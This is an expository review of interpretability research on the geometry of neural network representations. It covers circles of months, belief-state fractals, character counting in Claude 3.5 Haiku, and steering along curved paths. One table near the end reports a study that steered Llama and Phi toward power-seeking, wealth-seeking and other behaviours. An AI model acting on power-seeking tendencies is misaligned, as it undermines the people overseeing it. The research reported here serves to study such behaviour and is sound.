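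### Why the circle survives missing data

Karkada and colleagues also set the co-occurrence of every pair of months to the value expected by chance, so the co-occurrence table contained no direct evidence that January is close to February. The months still lay in order around a circle in 1,000-dimensional embeddings of a 25,000-word vocabulary.

The order of the months came from how often they occur with other words. "Ski" occurs with "December" more often than with "August", and the reverse is true of "beach". A table of co-occurrences between the 12 months and ten strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the ring, but replacing the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not work. If many words depend on the time of year, their shared pattern has an eigenvalue that grows with the number of such words, whereas erasing the co-occurrences between months changes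 only 144 matrix entries.

This recovery depends on compression. A model with as many dimensions as words could reproduce the altered entries exactly. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) shows how the number of dimensions affects the layout. Its network receives a list of which of 10,000 words occur in a passage of Wikipedia text, and is trained to compress the list to m numbers and rebuild it from them.

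With m = 1,000, the months formed a circle, and seasonal words lined up with the months they occur with. This overlap lets the network use the presence of "December" to help rebuild "Christmas". As m grew, the months' vectors became perpendicular to one another and the circle disappeared. Roman numerals kept their order at values of m where the months had already lost theirs.

In an artificial version with 12 features correlated in a ring, the network placed the features on a circle when it had fewer than 6 dimensions. With 6 to 10 dimensions it arranged them in opposite pairs, and with 12 it gave each feature its own direction. A circle in this kind of network therefore results from having few dimensions relative to the number of features.

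Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, has a similar effect. The squared weights add up to about d when a network stores d features separately, but only to m when it projects them onto m shared dimensions. When Prieto and colleagues added weight decay to a network with m = 800, clusters of related words that had weakened at that size reappeared. Language models have thousands of dimensions, but they also have to represent far more than the twelve months of the year, and developers usually train them with weight decay.

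### Symmetries other than the calendar

Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) prove in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* that the argument works for any symmetry. If a set of transformations of a family of words leaves the co-occurrence table unchanged, the mathematics of that set determines which shapes the embeddings can take. The table then determines the size of each shape and which shapes a small model keeps.

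Real co-occurrence tables are only approximately symmetric. In a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia, the calendar gap between two months alone explains 87% of the variation in their normalised co-occurrence. After alignment, the measured embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the predicted ones. Shuffling the months' labels reduced this to 0.35.

They also tested the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. Moving every chord up by the same interval should leave the statistics about the same, and so should inversion, which swaps major and minor chords. A table with exactly these symmetries explains 82% of the variation using 19 numbers. The theory predicts two interleaved circles, one of major chords and one of minor. The chords' measured positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 with the predicted ones.

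For stars and other objects in the sky, the predicted symmetry is rotation of a sphere. Five of seven language models had the expected pattern in their activations. Embeddings made from four astronomy books placed the objects with an average cosine similarity of only 0.55 to their true positions. The theory allows a value this low for so little text, but the result supports the theory much less strongly than the chords do.

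### Tracking a hidden state

Counts of word pairs miss any pattern that involves three or more words together. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, by Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), starts from the information a network needs to predict as well as possible. Their training text comes from hidden Markov models, which move among hidden states and emit a token at each move, and the network receives only the tokens.

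One example is a process that cycles through three hidden states, emitting 0 in the first, 1 in the second and a random bit in the third. Someone who knows this rule but starts reading at an unknown point has to work out which state the process is in. The belief state is the set of probabilities they should assign to the three hidden states.

| Tokens seen | "0" state | "1" state | "Random" state | Chance that the next token is 0 |
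|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

After a single 1, the process was twice as likely to have been in the "1" state, which always emits a 1, as in the "random" state, which does so half the time. It has since moved on one step, which gives the second row. In general, if η is the current belief written as a row of probabilities, and T⁽ˣ⁾ lists the probability of emitting token x while moving from each state to each other state, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

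η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, so that the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The last two rows give the same chance for the next token but different chances for the token after that. This later token is certain to be 0 after the sequence 0, 1, but it is 0 only a quarter of the time after the sequence 1, 0. A network that kept only its next-token prediction would lose information it needs one step later.

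Three probabilities that add up to 1 specify a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on Mess3, a process with three states and three tokens. Its possible belief states form a fractal in the triangle. They used linear regression to fit a map from the network's 64-dimensional activations to the belief states, and the mapped activations reproduced the fractal. The fractal emerged gradually during training and remained when they fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief state belonged to which input, the regression mapped every activation to the centre of the triangle.

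Another process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if exactly one of the two is 1. No pair of tokens is correlated, so a table of pairwise co-occurrences would show no structure. The process has 36 belief states, many with the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the network's representations of these states matched distances between the belief states well (R² = 0.95) but distances between next-token predictions poorly (R² = 0.31). The regression succeeded only when it used all layers, because the information was spread across them.

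This is strong evidence that prediction can produce geometry beyond what word counts explain, but weaker evidence about distance in the raw activations, because a linear regression can undo any linear stretch. The result does show that mixtures lie on straight lines, so a belief halfway between two others has a representation about halfway between theirs.

Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the three-bit process perfectly, even though its activations do not represent the belief states linearly. Optimal prediction requires the information in the belief state but not its linear layout, which gradient descent happened to produce.

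### How attention builds the fractal

Bayes' rule updates a belief one token at a time, but attention processes all earlier tokens in parallel. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied what a one-layer transformer does instead, and found two fractals in a network trained on Mess3. The first, between attention and the feed-forward step, has a different shape from the belief states, and the second, after the feed-forward step, matches them.

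They predict the intermediate fractal by assuming that each earlier token contributes its own correction, regardless of the other tokens:

r = π + Σₛ (πT^(|zₛ) T^(d−s) − π)

Here π is the belief before any tokens, zₛ is the token at position s, T^(|zₛ) updates the belief for that token alone, and T^(d−s) carries the result forward to the current position d. The sum runs over all positions up to d. In the network, each of the three tokens contributes a vector that points to one corner of a triangle, and attention adds these vectors with weights that shrink by a constant factor per token. The predicted factor is 0.55 for the settings in the main example, and the measured weights agreed closely. The geometry of a layer can thus reflect both the structure of the data and what the layer's architecture can compute.

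### Belief states in large language models

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, tested six open models on 40 processes they had never trained on. Each prompt contained 20,000 letters generated by one process, a hidden Markov model. The six models' predictions improved for the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Linear regression on the last 5,000 positions recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

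The controls are more informative than the scores alone, because text in which each letter depended on at most the one before it also scored surprisingly high for three of the four kinds of process. For most of the processes, the real text scored higher than this control, by a margin that varied with the one theory predicts. For two kinds of process, activations also predicted the beliefs better than the correct next-letter probabilities did, so the models represented more than their next prediction. This test is impossible for Mess3, because its beliefs and next-letter probabilities are linearly equivalent.

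Replacing one belief with another at the last ten positions, in the final third of the layers, moved the models' predictions towards those the new belief implies. Substituting random beliefs did not have this effect. But next-letter probabilities are a linear function of the belief, so the part of the representation that encodes them might account for the whole change. The processes were also chosen for their low randomness and distinctive geometry.

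It is less certain whether similar structures represent the hidden variables of ordinary language. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) trains a model on documents whose style moves among eight hidden states arranged in a ring. The probabilities of the states can be read from the model's activations, but knowing how one state leads to the next raises R² by only about 0.08, because a model that has only seen the eight states can recognise the current one after enough text. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searches a pretrained language model for triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents, and finds one case that both prediction and intervention support. It calls the question open for variables such as discourse type or a word's grammatical role.

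A belief state is a whole distribution rather than a single value, which also raises the question of what counts as a feature. In *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields*, Yocum, Allen and colleagues study features that, like beliefs, assign a number to every point of a space. They prove that the geometry of the space's embedding determines exactly which functions a linear readout can represent. This extends the link Modell found between the shape of a curve and the functions that linear readouts can compute from it.

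### Straight paths through time

Prediction may also favour a particular kind of path. If the representations of successive moments lie on a straight line at equal steps, we can predict the next one by extending the line:

zₜ₊₁ ≈ zₜ + (zₜ − zₜ₋₁)

The usual measure of curvature is the angle between one step and the next,

θₜ = arccos( (vₜ · vₜ₊₁) / (‖vₜ‖ ‖vₜ₊₁‖) ), where vₜ = zₜ − zₜ₋₁

which is 0° for a straight path. Raw video is usually far from straight. Suppose a single bright pixel moves across a dark screen, one pixel per frame. Each step turns one coordinate off and the next one on, and the angle between successive steps is 120°. Extending the line from the first two frames gives a pixel of double brightness that hasn't moved and another of negative brightness where the spot used to be. If the representation is the spot's position instead, the path is straight and the prediction is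 exact.

If successive steps have equal length s and the angle between them is θ, extending the line gives a prediction error of 2s · sin(θ/2). At 60° this error equals s, the same as for predicting no change. Extending the line is therefore more accurate than predicting no change only when the path is straight enough that θ is below 60°.

Hénaff, Goris and Simoncelli proposed in *Perceptual straightening of natural videos* (2019) that human vision straightens the path a video traces from frame to frame. They inferred the perceptual paths from how well people could tell pairs of frames apart, and found that natural videos follow straighter paths in perception than in pixels. Artificial videos that fade directly from one image to another are perfectly straight in pixels but were more curved in perception.

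Hosseini and Fedorenko (2023) measured curvature in language models as the angle between successive steps from one word's vector to the next. In trained models, curvature fell from the early to the middle layers, and it fell more in models that predicted text better. This fits the idea that prediction favours straight paths, but the evidence is a correlation across models that also differ in size and training. A lower angle doesn't show that a model predicts by extending the line, since attention can combine earlier words in many other ways. The angles also depend on the network's coordinates.

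A path also doesn't have to be straight to be predictable. The weekday ring turns by about 51° at each step, so extending the line from Monday to Tuesday by its own length misses Wednesday by 0.75 times the ring's radius. Rotating Tuesday's vector by the same angle gives Wednesday's exactly, and rotation is a linear operation that a network can easily perform. A network can also produce straight paths without learning anything useful, for example by representing each frame only by its number in the video.

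### Circles that arithmetic requires

In modular addition, numbers wrap around, so 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour clock. Prieto and colleagues trained a network on such sums, with each pair of numbers appearing only once across the training and test data. All pairs are therefore equally frequent, so co-occurrence can't place the numbers in any order. The network's embeddings still contained circles.

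The task itself explains them. If a network represents number a by the cosine and sine of its angle on the clock, it can add angles by multiplying coordinates:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

On the clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. These add up to 420°, the same direction as 60°, which is the position of 2. The network can then give each possible answer c a score of cos(a + b − c), which is highest for the right answer. Because the rule is the same for every pair, it also works for pairs outside the training set.

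Networks trained on modular addition often memorise all the training sums long before they can answer new ones. Liu and colleagues (2022) observed that the embeddings are disordered while the network only fits its training examples and form a ring when it generalises. Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that the circular structure builds up gradually, before the sudden rise in accuracy on new sums. The network already answers the training sums correctly during this build-up, so its embeddings change shape while those answers stay the same.

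Prieto and colleagues removed parts of the embeddings to test whether the circular coordinates matter. They ran the same test on a network that learned whether one American city lies north-west, north-east, south-west or south-east of another. A linear readout from that network, fitted on some cities, predicted the coordinates of others with an R² of 0.98.

| What remains of the embeddings | Accuracy on sums | Accuracy on city directions |
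|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 98% |
| Only the circle or map coordinates | 94% | 93% |
| Everything except those coordinates | 3% | 22% |

The coordinates make up less than 10% of the embedding dimensions but account for almost all of the accuracy, so the networks need the information in those directions. This doesn't show whether they need the circular layout itself, because removing the circle also removes most of the information about which number the network received. The best evidence that the layout matters is that it appears together with generalisation and that the trigonometric rule explains how the network uses it.

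Prieto and colleagues propose distinguishing the two kinds of circle by whether the features occur together in the data, as the months do and the numbers in these sums don't. Both causes can apply to a ring of months in a large language model, because its training text contains neighbouring months together and also questions such as what month comes five months after November. Finding the ring therefore doesn't show which cause produced it.

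### Geometry that memorisation didn't require

*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, by Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), reports that transformers trained to memorise the links of a graph learned embeddings that reflected the shape of the whole graph. Karkada and colleagues describe the layout as following the top eigenvectors of the graph's adjacency matrix. The task did not require this geometry, since a lookup table of each node's neighbours would have been enough. The result is hard to explain if geometric structures such as circles appear because they save space or help with new inputs.

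In a ring of seven nodes, one for each day of the week, the network learns only which days are adjacent. Monday never occurs with Wednesday or Thursday, so a lookup table treats those two pairs alike. But the adjacency matrix is circulant, and its top eigenvectors, after the constant one, are a cosine and a sine that complete one cycle around the ring. An embedding that uses these two as coordinates places Monday closer to Wednesday than to Thursday.

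Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue that the usual pressures, such as limited capacity, don't readily explain why training produces this layout rather than a lookup table. Their result seems to conflict with that of Prieto and colleagues, who found that circles disappeared when the network had enough room. The difference could come from the architecture or from how the task rewards exact reconstruction. Either way, an orderly layout is weak evidence that a network needed it for its task. Training itself may tend to produce such layouts, which may then help with later tasks that depend on the whole graph, such as finding a route.

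### Correct outputs with disordered internals

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared small networks that each draw one picture by taking a pixel's coordinates and outputting its colour. Some came from the website Picbreeder, where people had produced them by repeatedly choosing images they liked and letting the software vary them. The team trained the others by gradient descent to draw the same pictures.

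The networks produced nearly identical images but differed internally. In a Picbreeder network that draws a skull, changing a single weight could open the mouth or close an eye while the rest of the picture stayed coherent. In the trained network, changing a weight usually distorted unrelated parts of the image together. The team calls this kind of representation fractured, because it splits one regularity, such as the symmetry of a face, into several unconnected pieces, and entangled, because separate properties interfere with each other.

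These networks had to reproduce one picture each, so nothing in the task rewarded a layout that would also work for other pictures. In modular addition, by contrast, the network is tested on sums it has never seen. The picture experiment shows that correct outputs alone aren't enough to infer an orderly internal geometry, even when the outputs have an obvious structure that a simple representation could capture. The team hypothesizes that large models trained on varied text also have fractured representations, but an experiment on networks that each learned one picture doesn't show this.

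## Whether networks compute with their geometry

The weekdays lie in calendar order around a ring in Llama-3.1-8B, but the model may not use the ring. If one layer placed the days on a ring and the next multiplied both of the ring's coordinates by zero, a plot of the earlier layer's activations would still show the ring, even though no later computation used it.

Alternatively, the later layers might use the identity of the day but not the arrangement of the seven points. They could respond to each point separately. Another arrangement would then work equally well with different later weights, and the calendar order would be a by-product of the training data.

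Changing the activations while the model runs can rule out some of these possibilities. If erasing the plane that contains the ring makes the answers worse, the model depends on something stored there. If replacing Monday's position with Thursday's produces Thursday's answer, the stored information is the day. But a model that recognized each of the seven days separately, without using their arrangement, would give the same results. To find out whether the arrangement matters, researchers have to examine how the weights act on the whole set of points, or move the activation through the space between them.

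### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) explains in unusual detail how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. Many documents limit lines to a fixed width, so the model has to predict a newline whenever the next word won't fit. Its input is a sequence of tokens and doesn't include the number of characters in a token or a line.

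In a prompt from Gurnee and colleagues, the lines have at most 50 characters and the last one reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". That line has 42 characters, and the next word, "aluminum", would bring it to 51 with the space, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which brings the line to 46 and fits. Haiku can do this for widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line of a text it predicts newlines in the right places with high probability.

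A linear readout of the activations after layer 1 predicts the number of characters so far with an R² of 0.985, even though the counts don't lie along a straight line. The average layer-2 activations for each count from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and it takes six principal components to capture 95% of their variance.

Several attention heads build this curve together. Each token's embedding contains information about its length. A head in the first layer attends to the last newline for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. Its output roughly estimates the character count as the number of tokens times an average length of about four characters, corrected if the recent tokens are long or short. Each head's output is close to a straight line, and the curve appears only in their sum. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93,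 and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

### How sparse features tile the curve

The team found the curve using a dictionary of 10 million directions, obtained with a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Ten of the directions respond to the character count. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65. Because the ranges overlap, two directions are active together for most character counts. The ranges get wider as the count grows.

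Adding up just these ten directions, each weighted by its activity, rebuilds the curve closely, with slight kinks near the directions themselves. Dictionaries of other sizes divided the curve in much the same way, although some also contained directions that were active mainly in long lines or mainly near the end of a line. The curve is less fragmented than those Bhalla and colleagues found for years and temperatures, where no small group of directions rebuilt the whole curve.

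The ten directions and the curve describe the same thing, but the next step of the calculation is easier to follow in terms of curves. Curves let us describe it as a rotation instead of a long list of interactions between pairs of directions, such as "35 to 50 characters so far" with "previous line 40 to 60 characters long".

### Turning one curve against another

An attention head compares two tokens by taking a dot product. If the character count and the line width were each a single number, the dot product could only multiply them. A count of 42 and a width of 50 give 2,100, and so do a count of 30 and a width of 70, but the first line has eight characters left and the second has 40.

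On a circle, a dot product can measure a difference. Place the count i at an angle of 2.4° × i, so that 150 characters make a full turn, and the width k at 2.4° × k. If the head turns every count forward by the angle for eight characters, the dot product is

cos(2.4° × (k − i − 8))

which is largest when exactly eight characters remain, whatever the width. The peak is broad, since the value is still 0.91 when 18 characters remain. Averaging over this circle and two others that turn two and three times as fast lowers that value to 0.63. Three circles occupy six dimensions, the same number that captures most of Haiku's curve. Haiku's curve isn't exactly made of such circles, but waves of this kind explain at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of principal components.

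Spreading the counts over several dimensions also keeps neighbouring counts apart. If the counts lay at equal steps along a single ray from the origin, the vector for 150 would be 150 times as long as the vector for 1, and the model's normalisation would remove the differences in length.

Some of Haiku's attention heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, do something close to the rotation. Each newline token represents the width of the line it ended, and these representations lie on a second curve. The heads' weights rotate the curve of counts relative to the curve of widths so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The heads therefore attend strongly to the newline when the current line is almost full, at any line width.

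A single boundary head can't determine the remaining space, because its output is similar for 5 and 17 remaining characters. Haiku has several boundary heads with different offsets, and the outputs of three of them add up to an evenly spaced curve in two dimensions, which distinguishes all the relevant amounts of remaining space.

These heads are good evidence that the network computes with the arrangement of the counts. Where a linear map sends six independent vectors determines what it does to all of a six-dimensional space, so if the 150 counts were scattered at random in six dimensions, no linear map could line up every count with the one eight places further on. Giving each count its own independent direction would make this possible, but would take about 150 dimensions. The alignment also doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates for queries and keys, because reparametrising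 them leaves their dot products unchanged.

The last step compares the remaining space with the length of the next word. Near its end, the model represents these two quantities along nearly perpendicular directions with little curvature, at least from 1 to 15 characters. When the two are plotted against each other, the cases where the word fits lie on one side of a diagonal line, so a single weighted sum is enough to determine whether it fits. A flat boundary computed from the averages separated newlines from other tokens in real text with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some errors arise because Haiku can't always predict the next word.

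### Changing the count

Gurnee and colleagues then tested this account by erasing the subspace of the character counts in one early layer. This greatly increased the loss only where the next token was a newline. As a control, they also erased random subspaces of the same size.

They also changed the count at the end of the aluminum prompt. In three early layers, they subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another count. Changing just six dimensions this way was enough to alter whether Haiku broke the line. A similar swap worked for the space remaining on the line.

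Some of the counting heads also attend to the string "@@", which appears in listings of changes to computer code where a count might sensibly restart. In a further test, inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line drew these heads' attention away from the newline and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings tested lowered the newline's probability only moderately from its original 0.79. The few that lowered it a lot were mostly code symbols, and strings that drew more of the heads' attention tended to lower it more.

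The erasures and swaps show that Haiku uses the count, while the evidence that it uses the curve comes mainly from the weights of the boundary heads. The account is incomplete. For example, it doesn't explain how the model settles on one line width after seeing several lines of different lengths.

### The same curve in open models

Anthropic has not published Haiku's weights, so outsiders can't repeat these experiments on the same model. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) uses 1,000 documents wrapped at 150 characters to look for the curve in models that anyone can download.

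| Model | Newlines predicted correctly | Best R² for the count | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.87 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.85 | 95.3% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.72 | 97.4% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.74 | 95.4% |
| GPT-2 | 12–20%, depending on size | 0.36 | 78.8% |

In the better models, the counts lie in order along smooth curves. These curves are usually clearest somewhat later than in Haiku, at a median of layer 6. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B also have sparse features that respond to a limited range of counts. One Llama feature, for instance, is most active near character 62.

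The two Pythia models show why a visible curve isn't enough to establish that a model computes with it. The count is about equally easy to read from both, but the larger model predicts nearly twice as many newlines correctly. The smaller one may not use the count, or may fail at a later step, such as guessing the next word's length. T-Tech didn't intervene on any of the models. All the lines also had the same maximum width, so the results don't show whether these models turn one curve relative to another to handle different widths.

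### Distances in the activations and in the outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues ask whether the geometry of a model's activations matches the geometry of its outputs. They gave Llama-3.1-8B addition questions about weekdays, months, letters and people's ages, and reduced the average activation for each answer to 64 principal components. They then drew a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of short pieces, exactly through every average.

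They fitted a second spline to the average output probabilities. Its coordinates are the square roots of the probabilities, which makes straight-line distance proportional to the Hellinger distance. They then correlated distances along the two curves. For comparison, they correlated distances along the output curve with straight-line distances between the activations.

| Answers | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance between activations |
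|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that the two curves are approximately isometric, up to a common factor. The correlations are weaker evidence for this than they appear.

### Five points in order

Suppose two curves each pass through the points A, B, C, D and E. On one of them the steps between neighbours have lengths 2, 3, 2 and 3. On the other they have lengths 3, 2, 3 and 2, so every step that is short on one curve is long on the other. The correlation between the step lengths is −1, the worst possible. These are the distances for all ten pairs:

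| | AB | BC | CD | DE | AC | BD | CE | AD | BE | AE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One curve | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| Other curve | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 10 |

The correlation between the two rows is 0.95. Longer distances are sums of steps, so the differences between steps average out and the total depends mostly on the number of steps. With 24 points, the number of letters in the experiment, the same alternating pattern gives a correlation of 0.999.

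A correlation near 1 therefore requires little more than the same order and roughly even spacing on both curves. Wurgaft and colleagues noticed a related problem when measuring distances between points they had added between the averages. They left out pairs of points on the same stretch, because the distance between one such pair is part of the distance between another. But on an open curve, the distance between any two values that aren't neighbors also includes the shorter distances between them.

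Correlating the lengths of matching steps, such as the step from age 30 to 31 on each curve, would be more informative. The months may be the most interesting case, because 0.89 is low for two curves in the same order and suggests that their spacing differs.

The straight-line comparison has a different problem. On a curve that winds through many dimensions, the straight-line distance between distant values levels off, while distances along both the activation curve and the output curve keep growing. Hellinger distance also levels off, at 1, when measured directly between two output distributions instead of along their curve. Direct distances in the activations might therefore match direct distances in the outputs much better than the 0.36 for ages, which mainly shows that the activation curve bends a lot.

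### Steering along the curve

Wurgaft and colleagues also intervened on the last token's activation. For pairs of answers, they replaced it with each of 50 points on a path from one answer's average activation to the other's, and recorded the output probabilities. Along the spline, the probability moved through the answers in order, for example from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday. Along a straight line, it jumped between answers that aren't neighbours. Near the middle of some straight paths, unrelated tokens together had a higher probability than any single answer.

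To score how natural the outputs are, they took each output distribution p, found the nearest distribution q on the output curve, and calculated −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), which is zero when the two are identical. Adding this up over the 50 points gives the following totals, where lower is more natural:

| Answers | Along the curve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
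| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, steering along the curve was 2.8 times better, but for weekdays both totals are small. Dividing them by 50 gives a typical overlap Σ√(pᵢqᵢ) of 0.99 along the curve and 0.98 along the straight line, where 1 means identical. For ages the difference is substantial, with overlaps of 0.90 and 0.76. The score also doesn't measure order, so a path that jumps from Monday to Thursday scores well if it spends little time between them.

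Curved steering succeeds partly because of how the team built the curve. A spline from Monday to Thursday passes through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday. If the model responds to each average with the matching day, its output must also pass through Tuesday and Wednesday. This would happen even if the seven averages were scattered at random and someone joined them in calendar order. The team supplied the order for letters and ages. For weekdays and months, they took it from the angles of the averages in a plane, so that order does come from the activations.

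A harder test would fit the curve to the even ages only. If the point between 36 and 38 on that curve still made the model answer "37", the curve would have predicted an age that was not used to fit it.

The two kinds of steering differ in how much of the activation they change, as well as in the shape of the path. Curved steering changes 64 components and keeps the rest of the prompt's own activation, whereas straight steering replaces the whole vector. Some of the unnatural outputs on straight paths may therefore come from losing information specific to the prompt. Straight paths within the same 64 components would be a fairer comparison.

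The team's reverse experiment avoids much of this problem. They chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it, starting from a straight line and changing only 32 components. The search moved towards the activation curve. For weekdays, the path it found matched the curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line in the 64 components. For ages, the match was much weaker, with an R² of 0.47 for the path and 0.24 for the straight line. This pullback path depends on how the model responds to activations between the averages, so it is better evidence that the curve is related to the model's behaviour.

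The method also worked for structure that the model could not have learned in training. The team assigned unrelated nouns to the points of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model long random walks over the grid. Steering across a surface fitted to the 25 averages changed the predicted position along one grid axis and hardly changed it along the other. Here too, the team supplied the grid coordinates.

### A car in a valley

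Their last experiment uses a world model, a network that predicts what its surroundings will look like next. This one predicts the next frame of Mountain Car from the current frame and an action. Mountain Car is a simple simulation in which a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The encoder turns each frame into 64 numbers, and the car's positions form a curve in the resulting 64-dimensional space.

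Distances along this curve had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the output curve, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances. But the team calculated the "output" from an activation's distances to the average activation for each position, rather than using the network's prediction. Both curves therefore come from the same activations, which makes a close match almost guaranteed.

The predicted images are more convincing, because the network's own decoder produced them. On the path along the curve, the car moved smoothly up the hill. On the straight path, it became blurred or appeared in an ambiguous place, then jumped to its destination. The curve bends back so far that frames of the left wall and of the goal, at opposite ends of the track, have similar activations. A straight line between two points on the curve can therefore cross a region that matches no position of the car.

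### Beliefs about a list of numbers

Steering along a straight line can also change a property it was supposed to leave alone. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely match that distribution. Its activations therefore contain estimates of the mean and standard deviation, and the activations trace a curve as either one varies.

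The two estimates can change at different speeds. When the mean of the list switched from 300 to 700, the model's predicted mean followed quickly, but its predictions became more spread out and took about 300 tokens to narrow again.

Sarfati and colleagues tried to steer the model from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500 by moving its last-layer activations halfway along the straight line to the average activation for a mean of 700. The predicted mean reached 500, but the spread became much larger than the intended 100. Moving the activations along a spline through the averages for intermediate means kept the spread close to 100.

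Curvature alone doesn't explain this result. The log-probability of a number x under a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ is −(x − μ)²/2σ² plus a constant. Averaging it for means of 300 and 700 gives

−[(x − 300)² + (x − 700)²]/4σ² = −(x − 500)²/2σ² + constant

which is a normal distribution with mean 500 and the same σ. After the last layer, the model only rescales the vector and computes the scores linearly. Halfway between two exactly normal predictions, it should therefore predict a normal distribution around 500, and the rescaling should if anything make it narrower. The widening must come from ways in which the model's predictions aren't normal. One possibility is that its probabilities level off far from the mean instead of continuing to fall, so that the halfway prediction is nearly flat from 300 to 700.

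Like the other splines, this one goes through averages for known values, including the target of 500. The experiments also involve only numbers, where the right prediction is known exactly, so they don't show that a model's beliefs about things like a speaker's intentions form similar curves.

### Where straight steering does as well

Most practical steering targets traits such as rudeness, which have no natural scale of values. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) propose a curved method that doesn't need one. It computes new coordinates from products of the activation's numbers, moves in a straight line in those coordinates from examples without the trait towards examples with it, and converts the result back to an activation. The path is generally curved in the original space.

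They first tried the method on artificial data with adjustable curvature. At low curvature, straight and curved steering worked about equally well. At high curvature, straight steering pushed points far from the data, and stronger steering widened the gap.

The results on two small language models were mixed. The first four rows give the largest increase, in percentage points, in the probability of choosing an answer that shows the behaviour. The remaining rows give the increase in another model's rating of the trait, on a 100-point scale.

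| Behaviour or trait | Llama, curved | Llama, straight | Phi, curved | Phi, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Accepting correction | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |

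Curved steering had the larger effect in ten of the 16 comparisons and straight steering in five, with one tie. On Llama, straight steering had a much larger effect for humour and rudeness. These scores measure how strongly a method changes behaviour, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues measured how natural the outputs remain, so the two studies test different advantages.

Raval and colleagues attribute the benefit to curved activation spaces, but their measure of curvature is doubtful. They train networks to compress activations into short codes, then divide the geodesic distance between two activations by the straight-line distance between their codes. They count any ratio other than 1 as distortion. But the two distances are in different units, so a decoder that doubled every distance would give a ratio of 2 even in a flat space.

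### Consequences for probes and steering vectors

A linear probe is a weighted sum of an activation's numbers that researchers fit to predict some property. The probe for character counts in Haiku reached an R² of 0.985 on a curve that twists through six dimensions. A high score means that the weighted sum approximates the property. This is enough for reading the property, but a curve of almost any shape could produce such a score.

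A linear probe can become unreliable outside the range used to fit it. On a circle, a linear readout that increases with the angle near one point keeps increasing for a quarter of a turn, then decreases. Similarly, Sarfati and colleagues found that a probe that separated lists with a mean of 300 from lists with a mean of 350 became less accurate on pairs of means farther away, although separate probes for each mean were 87% to 99% accurate, depending on the layer.

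The direction used to read a feature can be the wrong direction for changing it. Suppose a network represents two features z and n as the vector (z, z + n). Taking the dot product with (1, 0) gives z exactly. But adding (1, 0) to the vector gives (z + 1, z + n), which represents z + 1 and n − 1. To change z alone, we have to add a multiple of (1, 1). This problem arises even in a flat space, and curvature adds another, because the right direction for changing a feature then depends on the feature's current value.

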